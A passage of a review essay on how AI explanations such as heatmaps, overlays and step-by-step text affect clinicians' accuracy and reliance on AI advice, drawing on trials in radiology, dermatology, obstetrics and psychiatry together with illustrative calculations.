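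The haemorrhage trial is therefore good evidence that pointing to a bleed helps readers, but weak evidence that showing them what a network's output was based on does. A heatmap from a real classifier might not point to the bleed, just as most heatmaps in the tests on brain tumours did not point to the tumour.

Annotations also help readers catch false alarms more than missed bleeds. If the AI wrongly reports a bleed, the reader can look at the marked spot and may recognise a harmless calcium deposit, which is also bright on CT. When the AI misses a bleed, there is presumably nothing to mark, so the reader still has to search the whole scan.

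### Trials without a plain prediction

Many trials compare an entire AI product with no AI. AI-REACT, a British study of head CT (Novak, 2026), tested qER, a commercial program that lists the abnormalities it detects and marks their locations with an overlay on the relevant slices. With qER, readers detected more critical abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. Emergency clinicians became about as sensitive as radiologists.

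The overlay could have produced all of this improvement or none of it. The list of abnormalities alone might have prevented missed diagnoses, and the overlay might have caused the false alarms by drawing attention to harmless spots. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third condition in which readers saw the list without the overlay.

A trial in dementia has the same limitation. *Cerebra* (2026) presents an AI system that combines several kinds of patient data and displays its assessment and the main risk factors on a dashboard. Six clinicians each judged 40 patients' risk of a dementia diagnosis within three years, 20 with the dashboard and 20 without. The dashboard raised their accuracy from 65.8 to 83.3 per cent. This is a large gain from a small group, but clinicians who ignored the risk factors and copied the system's assessment might have improved just as much. Most of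 the clinicians rated the displayed factors as mostly accurate and highly relevant, but these ratings don't show that the explanation helped them.

### Why trials disagree about reliance

Earlier research mostly warned of the opposite problem, over-reliance, which *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes as the most common error in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In *Do as AI say*, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a person. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, reports that radiologists who consulted the AI's suggestion had a 78 per cent chance of being right when it was correct and a 72 per cent chance of being wrong when it was incorrect. They often looked at the heatmap, sometimes before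 the suggestion, but error rates did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a more extreme test, in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system for classifying heart sounds and lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. Systems rarely fail so abruptly in practice, and more than a third of the participants were still in training.

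*Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and heart recordings. AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and they lost more accuracy by doing so. They had formed their own view before they saw the AI's advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

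Part of the disagreement comes from how often the AI was right. In the haemorrhage trial, it was right about 40 cases and wrong about 10, so readers had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept incorrect advice. A reader who rejected 15 per cent of correct advice and accepted 40 per cent of incorrect advice would make six errors of under-reliance and four of over-reliance, despite being much worse at spotting bad advice. If the AI were right about only 25 of the 50 cases, the same reader would make about four errors of under-reliance and ten of over-reliance. The finding that under-reliance does more harm therefore applies to accurate systems and cannot be assumed to hold for depression classifiers, which are often wrong at new hospitals.

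### Different effects on different readers

An average can also hide opposite effects. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The participants first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation used heatmaps to match parts of the image with similar parts of training images.

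The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 when the explanation was added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since everyone completed the stages in the same order. Six participants did better with explanations than with the estimate alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but a hospital could identify them only after they had used the explanations. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much it influenced their decisions.

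They defined reliance by whether the model's estimate was closer to the true age than the participant's own first estimate. Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, a sonographer estimates 200 and the model estimates 206. Moving towards the model's figure is appropriate reliance, and ignoring it is under-reliance. If the model had estimated 230, moving towards its figure would be over-reliance. Participants relied on the model appropriately for 66 per cent of images without explanations and 69 per cent with them, again not a significant difference.

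The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied all its estimates. One of them thought that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation anyone needed, which is London's argument for relying on tested systems. But the task was unusual, because sonographers normally measure the fetal head and none of the participants had trained to judge age by eye. Several found the explanations confusing, partly because the matched images showed different parts of the skull.

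Explanations can also make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a study in which 116 clinicians judged images of skin lesions without AI, then with its diagnoses, and then with explanations too. The explanations named the signs of melanoma that the system had detected and outlined them on the image. They increased confidence and trust but not accuracy, and greater confidence is useful only if doctors gain it mainly when they are right. A follow-up with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports an improvement in accuracy as well.

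### Written explanations

Radiologists in the dementia interviews preferred written explanations to heatmaps, but text can persuade readers who cannot judge it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. The explanations included heatmaps, similar images and text written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

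DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved lay participants' accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than a plain prediction or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with written explanations and by 14.6 per cent with the prediction alone. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right.

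The doctors were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with written explanations and 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that explanations harmed them. With written explanations, their confidence better matched whether they were right. Orson Xu, the lead author, concludes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

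Participants also relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. This suggests asking doctors to make their own judgement first, a technique called cognitive forcing, but it did not improve performance in the heart-sound experiment. When the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

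*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study with clinicians, reports that written explanations led to severe over-reliance but could help when combined with heatmaps. Explanations were most useful when good advice came with a good explanation and bad advice with a bad one. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis deprives clinicians of the warning that a bad explanation would give.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for text explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right, how much more accurate the radiologists with AI were than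 those without it, and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The last two columns cover answers in which the diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 correct | Gain over no AI | Matched when right | Matched when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
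| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. Their data support this when reasoning is compared with the ranked list, whose first choice the radiologists followed even when it was wrong. But the radiologists matched the model's wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer, at 30.4 and 30.6 per cent.

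GPT-4 also got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step. If radiologists are right 90 per cent of the time with correct advice and 40 per cent with incorrect advice, one extra correct answer would raise their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, about a third of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over short answers. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's answers were right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the radiologists scored 89.6 per cent with short answers and 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison used fewer cases, so it may have missed a real effect.

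The short answers often included some reasons too. For example, one linked a mass in the eye and deposits in the liver to a spreading cancer. The experiment therefore compared longer explanations with shorter ones more than it compared advice with and without explanations. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its diagnosis.

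### Explanations that a reader can check

An explanation can improve decisions by helping readers tell good advice from bad. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tests this with mazes instead of patients. The AI's route sometimes went through a wall, and one kind of explanation highlighted this in blue. People over-relied on the AI less when the explanation made its mistake easier to see. Only 31 participants saw the two versions designed to make mistakes most obvious, but the result is plausible because noticing that a line crosses a wall takes no medical training.

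A trained reader can similarly check an annotation on a head CT by looking for fresh blood at the marked spot. A marked hippocampus is harder to judge because the hippocampus also shrinks with age and in other diseases. When the mark is for depression, the reader has nothing visible to check.

Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 scans, and a reader with no other information has to answer yes or no for each. The reader follows the AI's advice 75 per cent of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. The percentages below are invented to show how two kinds of mark could change the result.

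| What the reader sees | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 75% | 75% | 65 |
| Answer and a mark the reader can check | 95% | 30% | 90 |
| Answer and a persuasive mark the reader cannot check | 90% | 90% | 74 |

The mark that the reader cannot check raises correct decisions from 65 to 74 because the reader follows a fairly accurate system more often, even though the mark contains no information about which advice is right. A trial could therefore find that explanations improve accuracy even if they are meaningless. With a depression classifier that is right 62 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise correct decisions only from 56 to 60. With a classifier that is right 51 per cent of the time, the change would make almost no difference to correct decisions, but the reader might feel more confident.

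Researchers could detect this effect by adding a condition with sham explanations, such as heatmaps taken from other patients. Radiologists looking for a bleed should notice that the marks are in the wrong place. If psychiatrists improved as much with sham heatmaps as with real ones, the content of the heatmaps could not explain the improvement.

Psychiatric trials would be more informative if they asked readers to predict an outcome that is not yet known, such as whether a patient will respond to a drug, and then waited for the result. Diagnosis is a less useful test because readers who receive the patient's interview already have the evidence behind the reference diagnosis. With only the MRI, they can do little more than guess.

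Persuasive but mistaken advice can also harm treatment decisions in psychiatry. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect recommendations made clinicians' decisions worse.
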